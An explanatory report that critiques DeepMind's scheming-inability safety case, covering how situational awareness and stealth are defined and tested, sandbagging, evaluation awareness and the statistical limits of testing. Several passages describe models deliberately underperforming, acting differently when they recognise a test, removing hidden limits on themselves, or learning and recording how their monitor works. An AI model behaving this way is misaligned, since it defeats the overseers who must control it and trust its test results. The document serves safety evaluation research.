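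Test results can change when a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios. They usually acted more safely when they recognised the scenario as a test, but recognising it sometimes led them to misbehave. The weapons-risk assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate subsection on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

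Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model that recognised the test and failed it on purpose would get the same score as a model with no situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues therefore object that the safety case assumes the lack of ability it is meant to show. DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation but gave no argument for ruling it out.

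### Why "basic" does not set a level

Each part of the definition can be read loosely or strictly. None of the examples below comes from DeepMind.

| Part | Easy reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | It is a language model | Which of its actions a monitor checks, and how soon |
| Using | It writes less when told about a length limit | It plans its work around the monitor |
| Seeking | It opens a file that the task mentions | It looks for the monitor's settings without being asked |

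If "basic situational awareness" is interpreted loosely, almost any current AI agent has it, which would make DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it false. Stricter interpretations make the claim plausible but, as with a high threshold for stealth, they also make it harder to show that a model needs that much capability to cause severe harm.

The definition also doesn't specify how the parts combine. A model might know a lot about its deployment and use that knowledge well, but never look for more. This model lacks basic situational awareness if all three parts are required, but may have it if a high level in two parts can make up for a low level in the third.

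Even the reviewers are inconsistent about the level of situational awareness required. In one of their risk analyses, they say DeepMind assumes that a dangerous model needs both stealth and situational awareness at "top-human level", but the claim under review requires only "basic" awareness.

Barrett and colleagues checked the two sources that DeepMind cited as expert consensus on the need for basic situational awareness, and found that neither specifies how much is needed. A 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra describes how a model could deceive its overseers by reasoning about its training and deployment, which supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some awareness. The other source, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, makes a similar point about deception but also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score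 well. These failures undermine the broader top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram, though not a claim about scheming alone.

### Measures since 2023

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested an ability that a model would need to apply facts about itself. They trained models on written descriptions of fictional chatbots, one of which answered in German, but included no examples of its answers. They then prompted the models to respond as that chatbot and checked whether they replied in German. They did, but only after training on many rewordings of the description, and larger models did better. This matters for safety because a model might read about a test during training and act on the information much later, when the prompt doesn't mention it.

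Rudolf Laine and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Among other tasks, a model must recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, and tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

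Google DeepMind's eleven tests measure a model's actions instead of its answers. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of them. Its scores were broadly similar to the Gemini 2.5 models' scores, with notable gains on one test about reading logs and another about approved directories. DeepMind gave every model except Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 50 attempts, and ran the models with software that prompted them to reason step by step and reflect on their work.

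None of these measures establishes how much situational awareness is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues describe the work of Berglund's and Laine's teams as showing that situational awareness is real, measurable and apparently greater in larger models, but neither team argued that any particular amount was necessary or sufficient for severe harm. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the required abilities, but its report doesn't specify how many solved tests would have changed that conclusion. The report also states that DeepMind has no explicit criteria for accepting risk in this area because the research is at an early stage.

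Google's framework comes closest to setting a danger level. A model reaches it when it has "enough" situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Like DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, this one defines the required capability by its result, and the framework doesn't name the tests that would show whether a model has reached it.

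Google has also reclassified the level. In 2025, it was a critical capability level, the category for severe harm. In April 2026, Google made it a tracked capability level, a new category, but hardly changed its definition. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post about the update, describes the new category as covering harm that is "significant but not severe". A level at which lesser harms may begin is useful as a warning, but it can't show how much awareness severe harm requires.

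### The eleven tests

Most of the tests work like "Max Tokens", in which an agent must write a long text but a setting in its own configuration file severely limits how much it can write at a time. Nobody tells the agent about the limit. It can finish only by noticing the problem, finding the setting and changing it.

According to Barrett and colleagues, the agent in nine of the eleven tests must realise that it can't finish unless it modifies a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other getting information from logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests.

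The difference matters when a model fails every test. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of failing each test for a reason unrelated to awareness, such as trouble with the file format. If the eleven tests were independent, the chance of failing them all for such reasons would be 0.4<sup>11</sup>, or about 1 in 24,000. If the model always passes or fails the nine similar tests together, the chance is 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 1 in 16. The overlap also distorts partial scores. A model that passed only the tool test and the log test would score 2 out of 11, even though it passed two of the three distinct kinds of test.

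The tests also cover the definition unevenly. They mostly check whether a model seeks and uses information about a technical limit, and don't directly check what it knows about its developer, its users or the people who oversee it. The reviewers found no argument from DeepMind that the tests cover all three parts of its definition. The setting is also narrow, with an agent working on a Linux computer with access to configuration files and sometimes to its own code. An assistant that handles email for a sales team would have different things to discover.

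Most of the tests last a single session, so they can't detect awareness that builds up over several. An agent with long-term memory could find one detail on Monday and another on Thursday, and put them together the following week.

The reviewers also object that DeepMind set the pass rate arbitrarily, and elsewhere they quote DeepMind's description of thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". They worry that the pass rate may be too low. If a model counts as aware once it reaches this rate, a low rate is the cautious choice because more models will count as aware. A rate that is too high would be more dangerous in an inability argument. Either way, readers can't judge the rate without knowing how much awareness it represents.

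### Failing a test without lacking awareness

An agent may realise that a setting is cutting off its output but not know how to edit the file. It may also give up too early or break something else while trying. Barrett and colleagues list weak tool use, persistence and problem-solving as alternative explanations for failure.

An agent may also be aware of the limit and choose not to change it. It might be hiding its abilities, or it might be well-behaved and assume that the limit is deliberate and that it shouldn't change its own settings. It would fail DeepMind's tests in the same way in both cases. The reviewers point out that DeepMind didn't examine the models' internal workings or use special techniques to bring out hidden abilities.

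Testers could distinguish between some of these explanations by repeating a test and giving the agent more help. If the agent fails even after being told which line of which file to change, it probably lacks the tool skill. If it succeeds once it has permission to change its settings, it may have noticed the limit and held back. If it succeeds only after being told that a limit exists, it probably hadn't noticed.

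They could also read the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible. If the model mentions the limit in its reasoning, it noticed the limit, even if it never touched the file. The lack of a mention is weaker evidence that it didn't notice, because a model may not write down everything that affects its decisions.

### What the failures do show

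Despite these faults, the tests provide evidence about the behaviour they measure. A model that could reliably discover and remove hidden limits on itself should pass many of them. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the models don't reliably discover and remove such limits, and only weak support to the claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that matters in deployment.

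The tests also have an advantage over question-and-answer benchmarks, which a model can answer by reciting facts it has read about language models without connecting them to its own work. An agent that finds and lifts its own output limit has certainly used a fact about its deployment, so a rising score on these tests is a useful warning, regardless of what a low score means.

DeepMind could also reply that the reason for a failure doesn't matter much. An agent that can't edit a configuration file can't exploit what it knows about that file, and an inability argument only has to show that the agent can't do it. This is a good reply, but it supports a different claim, that the agent can't act on its awareness in this kind of environment. That claim is also likely to stop being true sooner. Developers are working hard to improve tool use, and a model that already understands its situation could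 become able to act on it after one update, whereas a model that doesn't would also have to gain that understanding.

The number of attempts also limits what the failures show. By the same arithmetic as in other repeated tests, a model that fails all 50 attempts could still succeed up to about 6% of the time. That may be reassuring for an agent that starts afresh each session, but not for one with a memory. If an agent finds out how its monitor works in only 2% of sessions, and saves what it finds in notes that later sessions can read, there is a 95% chance that the notes contain the information after 149 sessions.

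### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model may have little situational awareness of its own because it learned almost nothing about its developer from training and rarely explores. An engineer then sets it up as a coding agent, with a prompt that names the company, lists the systems the agent can reach and explains that a second model reviews changes to the payment code but not to the test code. A memory file adds notes from earlier sessions. The agent now has the facts it would need to hide a harmful change, even though it discovered none of them itself.

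Barrett and colleagues argue that a model with no situational awareness of its own could still cause severe harm if its prompt supplied the relevant information. The information might also build up through ordinary work, with no single exchange revealing enough to alert a monitor. Staff may also supply it, for example by giving an agent internal security documents to help with a task.

The prompt can greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose the model finds the relevant fact by itself in 5% of sessions and uses it 60% of the time when it has it. The model would succeed in 3% of sessions (0.05 × 0.6) if the prompt left the fact out, and in 60% if the prompt always included it.

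One argument for applying the term to the model anyway is that a model may run inside hundreds of products, and nobody can test them all, so a result for the model would be more widely useful. Another is that it seems odd to credit a model with awareness because someone gave it a list of facts. But people also learn most of what they know about their workplaces from others, and a new employee who has read the staff handbook knows the rules.

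For a safety case, the term should apply to the whole system, because the top-level claim is about what could happen in a particular deployment. The reviewers' model of such a system has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors, logs and the people who set tasks and approve changes. They say DeepMind tested only the language model. That is slightly unfair, since the tests ran an agent with tools on a computer, but the agent didn't have the memory, permissions or background documents of a real deployment.

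Google's 2026 framework partly adopts the wider view. It says the company's tests should use appropriate supporting software and other additions to also assess the systems people are likely to build with a model. A developer could go further by keeping details of the monitoring out of prompts and memory. It would then have to check that they stayed out, and part of its argument would rest on control instead of the model's inability.

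### An illustrative definition

The definition below is an example for a coding agent inside a company. The levels are invented, and a developer would have to justify them for its own deployment. Testers would run the agent with the same prompt, tools and memory that it has in deployment. The relevant facts are what the agent can change, which of its actions someone checks, and how soon.

| Part | Minimum level | Test | Side claim |
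|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing (*K*) | At the start of a session, the system can state at least two of the three facts in 1 session in 100 | Questions at the start of realistic sessions, with answers checked against company records | An agent that can't state the facts doesn't have them in a form it could act on |
| Using (*U*) | With the facts in its prompt, the system gets around a limit in 1 attempt in 100 | Tasks it can finish only by getting around a harmless limit, with permission to do so | An agent that can't get around harmless limits couldn't get around oversight either |
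| Seeking (*F*) | The system finds a missing fact in 1 session in 100 | Series of linked sessions with memory switched on, and facts placed in logs, settings and documents | The hiding places are at least as easy to search as those in the real deployment |

The system has basic situational awareness (*A*) if it can use the facts and either starts with them or can find them:

*A* = *U* ∧ (*K* ∨ *F*)

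A developer can therefore show that the system lacks basic situational awareness by showing either that it doesn't use the facts even when it has them, or that it neither starts with the facts nor finds them. The agent with the detailed prompt starts every session with the facts, so only the first option is available for it. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 100 would take about six times as many attempts as DeepMind made with Gemini 3 Pro, and every attempt would have to fail.

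The side claim for *U* is the easiest to challenge. Getting around a monitor may take different skills from lifting an output limit, and an agent hiding its abilities could deliberately fail both tests. Giving the agent permission in the test only addresses the case where it holds back out of caution.

The developer would also need a side claim for the definition as a whole, stating that a scheming system could not cause severe harm in this deployment without *A*. Whether a scenario is a counterexample to that claim can depend on the definition. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher accidentally runs an agent with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the agent copies credentials to an outside server. Barrett and colleagues list situational awareness as helpful but not necessary for this. But the agent first works out what it can access, which would count as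 seeking in the table above, and then uses what it finds. It would therefore have basic situational awareness under this definition, so the scenario would no longer be a counterexample.

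## How to check that a definition and its test hold up

A precise definition of "basic situational awareness" is of little use if its test measures something else. Even popular tests can have this problem. BBQ, a set of questions about social situations, is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model. But Desai, Truong and colleagues found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) that models' accuracy on BBQ tracks their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests. Inability arguments have a further problem because they rely on a model's failures, and a model can fail a test of an ability it has.

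### From an everyday word to a verdict

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. The framework separates the everyday notion, the written definition, the instrument used for measurement and the resulting measurements. A safety case then adds a claim about what the measurements mean. The examples below are invented.

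| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday notion | The agent understands its circumstances | People have different circumstances in mind |
| Written definition | It can find and use facts about who checks its work | The definition leaves out facts that the prompt supplies |
| Test | It must find and lift a hidden limit on its output | The test mostly measures skill at editing files |
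| Score | It succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts | The scoring program misreads some of the answers |
| Claim | It could not get around its monitor | The claim goes far beyond the score |

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from an everyday notion to a test without first defining the notion precisely. Their example is two well-known tests of stereotyping that relied on online workers but didn't tell them exactly what a stereotype was. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

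Writing the definition separately from the test lets more people check it. A security manager who can't read the test code can still say whether a definition of stealth covers the ways employees hide things. In one of Wallach and colleagues' examples, researchers define text that demeans social groups, and people with disabilities point out that the definition omits calling them "inspirational", a gap that looking for bugs in the test wouldn't reveal.

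Experience in aviation suggests that the definition deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check a system properly against its safety requirements. The requirements were at fault, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where they did not cover the failure of a single sensor. AI developers can't assume their tests will be as reliable, because they understand trained models less well than engineers understand autopilots.

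### What studies of AI tests have found

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review left out tests that companies publish without peer review, so the tests in safety cases could be better or worse.

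Some of the faults that Bean and colleagues describe make scores too high, as when a model has seen the questions during training. In an inability argument, that is the safer mistake, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Faults that make scores too low matter more. For example, about 21% of the benchmarks required a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

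Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their rankings of models with those from an earlier study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where a program looked for an exact answer in the model's free-form text. The gap probably arose because the earlier study put worked examples in its prompts and Desai and colleagues did not. The figures are rough because the comparison covered only three models. Still, a developer who saw only the lower scores could mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability. Bean and colleagues recommend testing extra skills such as formatting separately.

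Another way to check a test is to compare it with other tests. Models that do well on one test should generally do well on others that measure the same ability, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the test should correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Models often ranked quite differently on tests with the same safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", and some of the correlations between these tests were negative.

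A test can measure something other than what it is meant to measure. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. There is better evidence that a test of over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, measures what it is meant to. Its rankings of models were far closer to those from other over-refusal tests than to rankings by any ability that Desai and colleagues compared it with.

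A weak correlation does not prove that a test is bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. A strong correlation can also mislead, because generally capable models tend to do well on everything. Desai and colleagues did not correct for this.

DeepMind could run the same check on its eleven tests of situational awareness by giving a few dozen models those tests, ordinary coding tasks, and a question-and-answer test of situational awareness. If the models' rankings on the eleven tests were much closer to their rankings on the coding tasks than to those on the question-and-answer test, the eleven tests would probably be measuring skill as a coding agent.

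### Measured claims and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating what a test found from what it means. A "measured" claim states the result, such as "The agent failed this task in all 50 attempts." The safety case needs a conclusion drawn from that result, which they call a "useful" claim, such as "The agent lacks the situational awareness needed to cause severe harm." Test logs can confirm only the measured claim. Moving from it to the useful claim is a substitution, so that step needs a side claim to justify it.

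It helps to put an intermediate claim between the two, such as "the agent does not reliably find and remove hidden limits on itself". This covers the kind of behaviour the test measures but isn't limited to the particular attempts tested. The external reviewers did something similar in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They asked separately whether the tasks represented the ability, whether the results showed poor performance on them, and whether that performance would carry over to deployment. DeepMind's evidence was weakest on deployment.

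### How much a failure should change a reviewer's mind

Let *C* be a claim that a model lacks some ability, and *E* the evidence that it failed the tests. The weight of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(*E* given *C*) / P(*E* given not *C*).

The ratio divides the chance of these failures if the model lacks the ability by the chance of the same failures if it has the ability. A ratio of 1 means that the tests provide no evidence for or against the claim. Statisticians often use the logarithm of this ratio, which Bloomfield and Rushby trace to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

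A reviewer updates her confidence by converting it to odds and multiplying those odds by the ratio. If she is 70% confident in a claim before testing, her odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. The table uses invented probabilities for a narrow claim and a broad one.

| | Narrow: the model can't reliably do this kind of task | Broad: the model lacks the awareness that matters in deployment |
|---|---|---|
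| Confidence before testing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of failing if the claim is true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of failing if the claim is false | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ratio | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Odds after testing | 22.2 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Confidence after testing | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The same failures raise her confidence from 70% to 96% on the narrow claim but only to 82% on the broad one. The difference comes entirely from the chance that a capable model would fail. Suppose that, for a model with the broader awareness, there is a 45% chance that the tasks don't draw on that awareness or that the model hides it, and that in either case it is certain to fail. If its chance of failing is otherwise 10%, its total chance of failing is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.10, or about 0.5.

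She had most of her 82% confidence before anyone ran a test. If she had started at 40%, the same failures would have raised it only to 56%. When a safety case reports only the final figure, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the author's initial opinion. To estimate the ratio, she also has to imagine a capable model and ask how it could still fail, which people who hope to show that a model is safe may not do unprompted.

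The ratio also shows why more of the same evidence adds little. After one set of failures on tasks about configuration files, a second set is likely whether or not the model has the broader awareness. If the probability of a second set is 0.98 with that awareness and 0.90 without it, her confidence in the broad claim rises only from 82% to 83%. A different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, might have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20, which would raise her confidence from 82% to 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that a second piece of evidence helps most if, given the first, it would be surprising unless the claim were true.

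### The reviewers' grades for DeepMind's evidence

The reviewers' grades for DeepMind's evidence follow the same pattern as the invented ratios. They found "moderate" confirmation for the narrow claims about stealth and situational awareness, but only "weak" confirmation for the broad ones. A ratio of 9.5 may be too high for the narrow claim about situational awareness, because the reviewers thought the failures were only moderately more likely if that claim was true than if the model had some other weakness, such as poor tool use.

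For stealth, most of the support came from two of the five tests. In one, the model had to carry out a forbidden action and hide that it had done so. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. A third test, about breaking rules strategically over a long task, gave less support because a model could fail it through bad planning. The reviewers described the remaining two inconsistently, as weak evidence about stealth in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

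The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to look at it from several angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". This criticism is fair for a grade like "weak confirmation", because a board can't use it to decide whether to release a model. The reasons behind the grade are more useful, because DeepMind can use them to identify which tests to replace.

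Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small part of the cyber template and calculated that 95% confidence in its main claim would require 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. They doubted that anyone could be that sure about future events, but thought that trying to estimate the numbers improved the argument. They also used language models in place of a panel of experts so that outsiders could reproduce the estimates, though the estimates could still be wrong, especially if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

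### What repeated failures leave open

If a model fails 50 independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 6%. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for *p*, where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of attempts.

This limit applies only to the tasks in the test. Suppose a developer has three kinds of task, gives the model 50 attempts at each, and the model fails all 150. The developer has a good estimate for those three kinds, but it has sampled only three of the many kinds of situation the model could meet in deployment. Even if it had chosen them at random, the same formula with *n* = 3 gives a limit of 63%, however many times it runs each task. The model might therefore be able to handle more than half of the other kinds.

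The limit also applies only to the model as the developer tested it. With a better prompt or better tools, the same model might succeed more often, so a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so it also needs a claim about how much a determined user could raise the success rate. If experience showed that better prompts and tools never more than tripled that rate, the 6% limit would become about 18%.

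A multiplier doesn't help if the model underperforms on purpose, because its success rate could jump from zero to 100% once it had a reason to try. The developer then needs other evidence, such as results from training the model on the tasks or inspecting its internal workings.

Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a single run would miss. Bean and colleagues describe work by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from outputs that the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt. A safety case would have needed an argument that success was rare enough to be acceptable, because the claim that the models could not do the tasks would have been false.

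### The argument that testing can never be enough

The external reviewers also object more generally to relying on black-box testing, which examines what a system does but not how it works inside. They say that safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for a system that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this through black-box testing alone. They cite Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, for this view, which comes from long experience with conventional software.

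By the formula above, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial per second. Targets in other industries can be nearly as strict. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, gives one failure in 100 million hours for driver-assistance systems. To demonstrate that by driving, 10,000 cars would have to run day and night for more than three years without a failure.

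AI developers have an advantage over carmakers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies could finish three billion one-second trials in about five weeks. But if each trial took an hour, as a realistic attempt at sabotage might, the same copies would need more than 300 years. The trials would also have to match real use closely, and a model that recognised them as tests could behave differently once deployed.

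One reply is that the target applies to the whole system. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the same engineers argue for assuring the safe use of AI instead of trying to show that the AI is safe. If a model takes some harmful action at most once in 1,000 uses, and a separate guard misses at most one such action in a million, the action gets past the guard at most once in a billion uses. It may also be possible to verify a simple guard by mathematical proof, which currently can't be done for a large model.

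The multiplication works only if the guard fails independently of the model. A telecoms engineer in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wants one AI system to write code and a different one to write the guardrails around it, for the same reason that companies don't let developers test their own work. This reply also relies on a safeguard, so it is no longer a pure inability argument.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way to certify that a system's failure probability is below a chosen figure without access to the model's internals. The certificate covers only a defined range of inputs, so a separate check has to detect when the system leaves that range. The method therefore suits a system with predictable inputs, such as one that sorts invoices, better than an agent whose tools expose it to a wide range of situations.

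Bloomfield and Rushby point out that reviewers can also combine a test record with other reasons for confidence. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure, from the system's design, that it can never fail in a certain way, and she then sees 1,000 uses without such a failure. If she is wrong about the design, common failures would probably have shown up in those uses, and rare ones are unlikely to occur in the next use. The chance that the next use fails is therefore at most about 1 in 25,000. Lowering that chance to one in a billion would still take about 39 million uses without a failure, rather than three billion.

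The objection therefore succeeds against a safety case that relies only on tests the model failed, as DeepMind's largely does, but it is much weaker against one that also uses safeguards, evidence about the design and a record of use. It also doesn't follow that a reviewer must be 99.9999999% sure that a model lacks an ability, because a model that has the ability may never use it.

### Independent raters and borderline cases

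A simple way to check a definition is to give it to two people, have them apply it separately to the same cases, and measure how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually correct for it. The Brennan–Prediger kappa does this with the formula

κ = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *p* is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *k* is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

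Bean and colleagues had reviewers assess 46 papers twice and reported a mean kappa of 0.524 across 30 questions. If every question had been yes-or-no, that would mean agreement on about 76% of answers. The reviewers were experts using the same questions, so a developer shouldn't expect two board members to agree perfectly about "severe harm".

Kappa depends heavily on which cases the raters are given. Suppose two raters apply a definition of severe harm to 40 borderline incidents, such as variations on the CrowdStrike outage, and agree on 32. Kappa is then 0.6. If the developer adds 60 obvious cases, from a broken phone to a nuclear war, and the raters agree on all of them, kappa rises to 0.84 even though the definition is no clearer. A developer should therefore report kappa for the borderline cases separately.

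Disagreements between raters are often more useful than the agreement score, because they show which words in the definition need work. Wallach and colleagues suggest pilot studies to find these problems, and guidelines that include counterexamples as well as examples. But agreement can't show that a definition is right. If a definition of severe harm covers only incidents that kill more than 100 people, two raters will rarely disagree about how to apply it, and they will both leave out a stolen election.

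### Cut-offs set before testing

A developer that chooses its cut-off after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model passes. For example, when Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational-awareness tests, readers couldn't tell whether solving four or eight would have changed DeepMind's conclusion.

The same problem arises with the choice of prompts, the number of attempts and the rules for discarding broken runs. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of looking safe under any one way of scoring the tests. If the developer tries five ways and reports the most favourable, that chance rises to 41%, assuming the five results are independent. The developer should therefore fix all these choices in advance.

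*Bounding the Black Box* requires the developer to specify the failure limit before the system is certified. But fixing a number in advance doesn't justify it. Setting DeepMind's pass rate earlier would not have answered the objection that it was arbitrary.

### Rerunning the argument under rival definitions

When experts disagree about a definition, a developer can run the argument under several and see whether the conclusion holds. For example, Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks rank models alike because they measure the same concept or because they use the same answer format. When they divided formats into three types, both seemed to matter, with an effect of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two types, based on whether an AI model graded the answers, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and that of concept fell to −0.058. The conclusion that format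 matters therefore holds under both definitions, but the conclusion that a shared concept matters holds only with three types.

The same check can be applied to the reviewers' criticism of DeepMind. They cite three disasters to argue that severe harm doesn't require top human-level stealth. Two of the three count as severe under the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and all three would count under a $400 million threshold. None would count under OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, which would leave the reviewers without a historical counterexample. Their criticism that DeepMind supplied no data on how well oversight works is stronger because it holds under all three thresholds.

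This check takes very little work when the definitions differ only in where they set the threshold, because the developer can reuse the same results. It takes more work when a rival definition requires new tests, for example because it counts long-term memory as part of "the model".

### Outside review

People who write a definition know what they meant by it, so they may not notice that others read it differently. Examples of checks by outsiders include the external review of DeepMind's case and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

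When they first read DeepMind's case individually, the reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, already saw many of the problems they later described. They note that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A developer could therefore send reviewers its definitions and system description first, and run expensive tests only after both sides agree on what the terms mean.

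Outside reviewers make mistakes too. The main text of the DeepMind review puts severe harm at 100–1,000 deaths, while its appendix puts it at more than 100, with no upper limit. Other people can catch such errors when a review is published, and the reviewers argue for open review even where a developer has to keep some of its evidence confidential.

### Conditions for expiry

A definition and its test can be sound when a developer first uses them but fail later. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must recheck a test whenever they use it in a new context. For an AI model, even an update that switches on long-term memory can create a new context.

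DeepMind's four-month limit is an informal expiry condition. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card explains part of the reasoning. DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model doesn't reach one, the company assumes no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the dangerous level. That assumption could fail if progress sped up between rounds. Anthropic's former rule of retesting after every fourfold increase in effective compute was easier to check because it depended on a measured quantity as well as a date.

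The reviewers also want developers to keep collecting information while the model is in use, including near misses and changes in test scores. A developer might commit to withdrawing its safety case if the model's success rate on any stealth test rose above 10%, or if any team gave the model access to a system not on the approved list. Somebody would need a way to find out that this had happened and the authority to withdraw the safety case.

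Stealth needs an additional condition, because a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat the tests meant to detect stealth. The model's scores could rise as it improved, then fall once it learned to hide what it could do. A developer who watched only for high scores would miss this, so developers should also investigate unexplained drops, particularly if the model's scores on related skills, such as planning and coding, are still rising.
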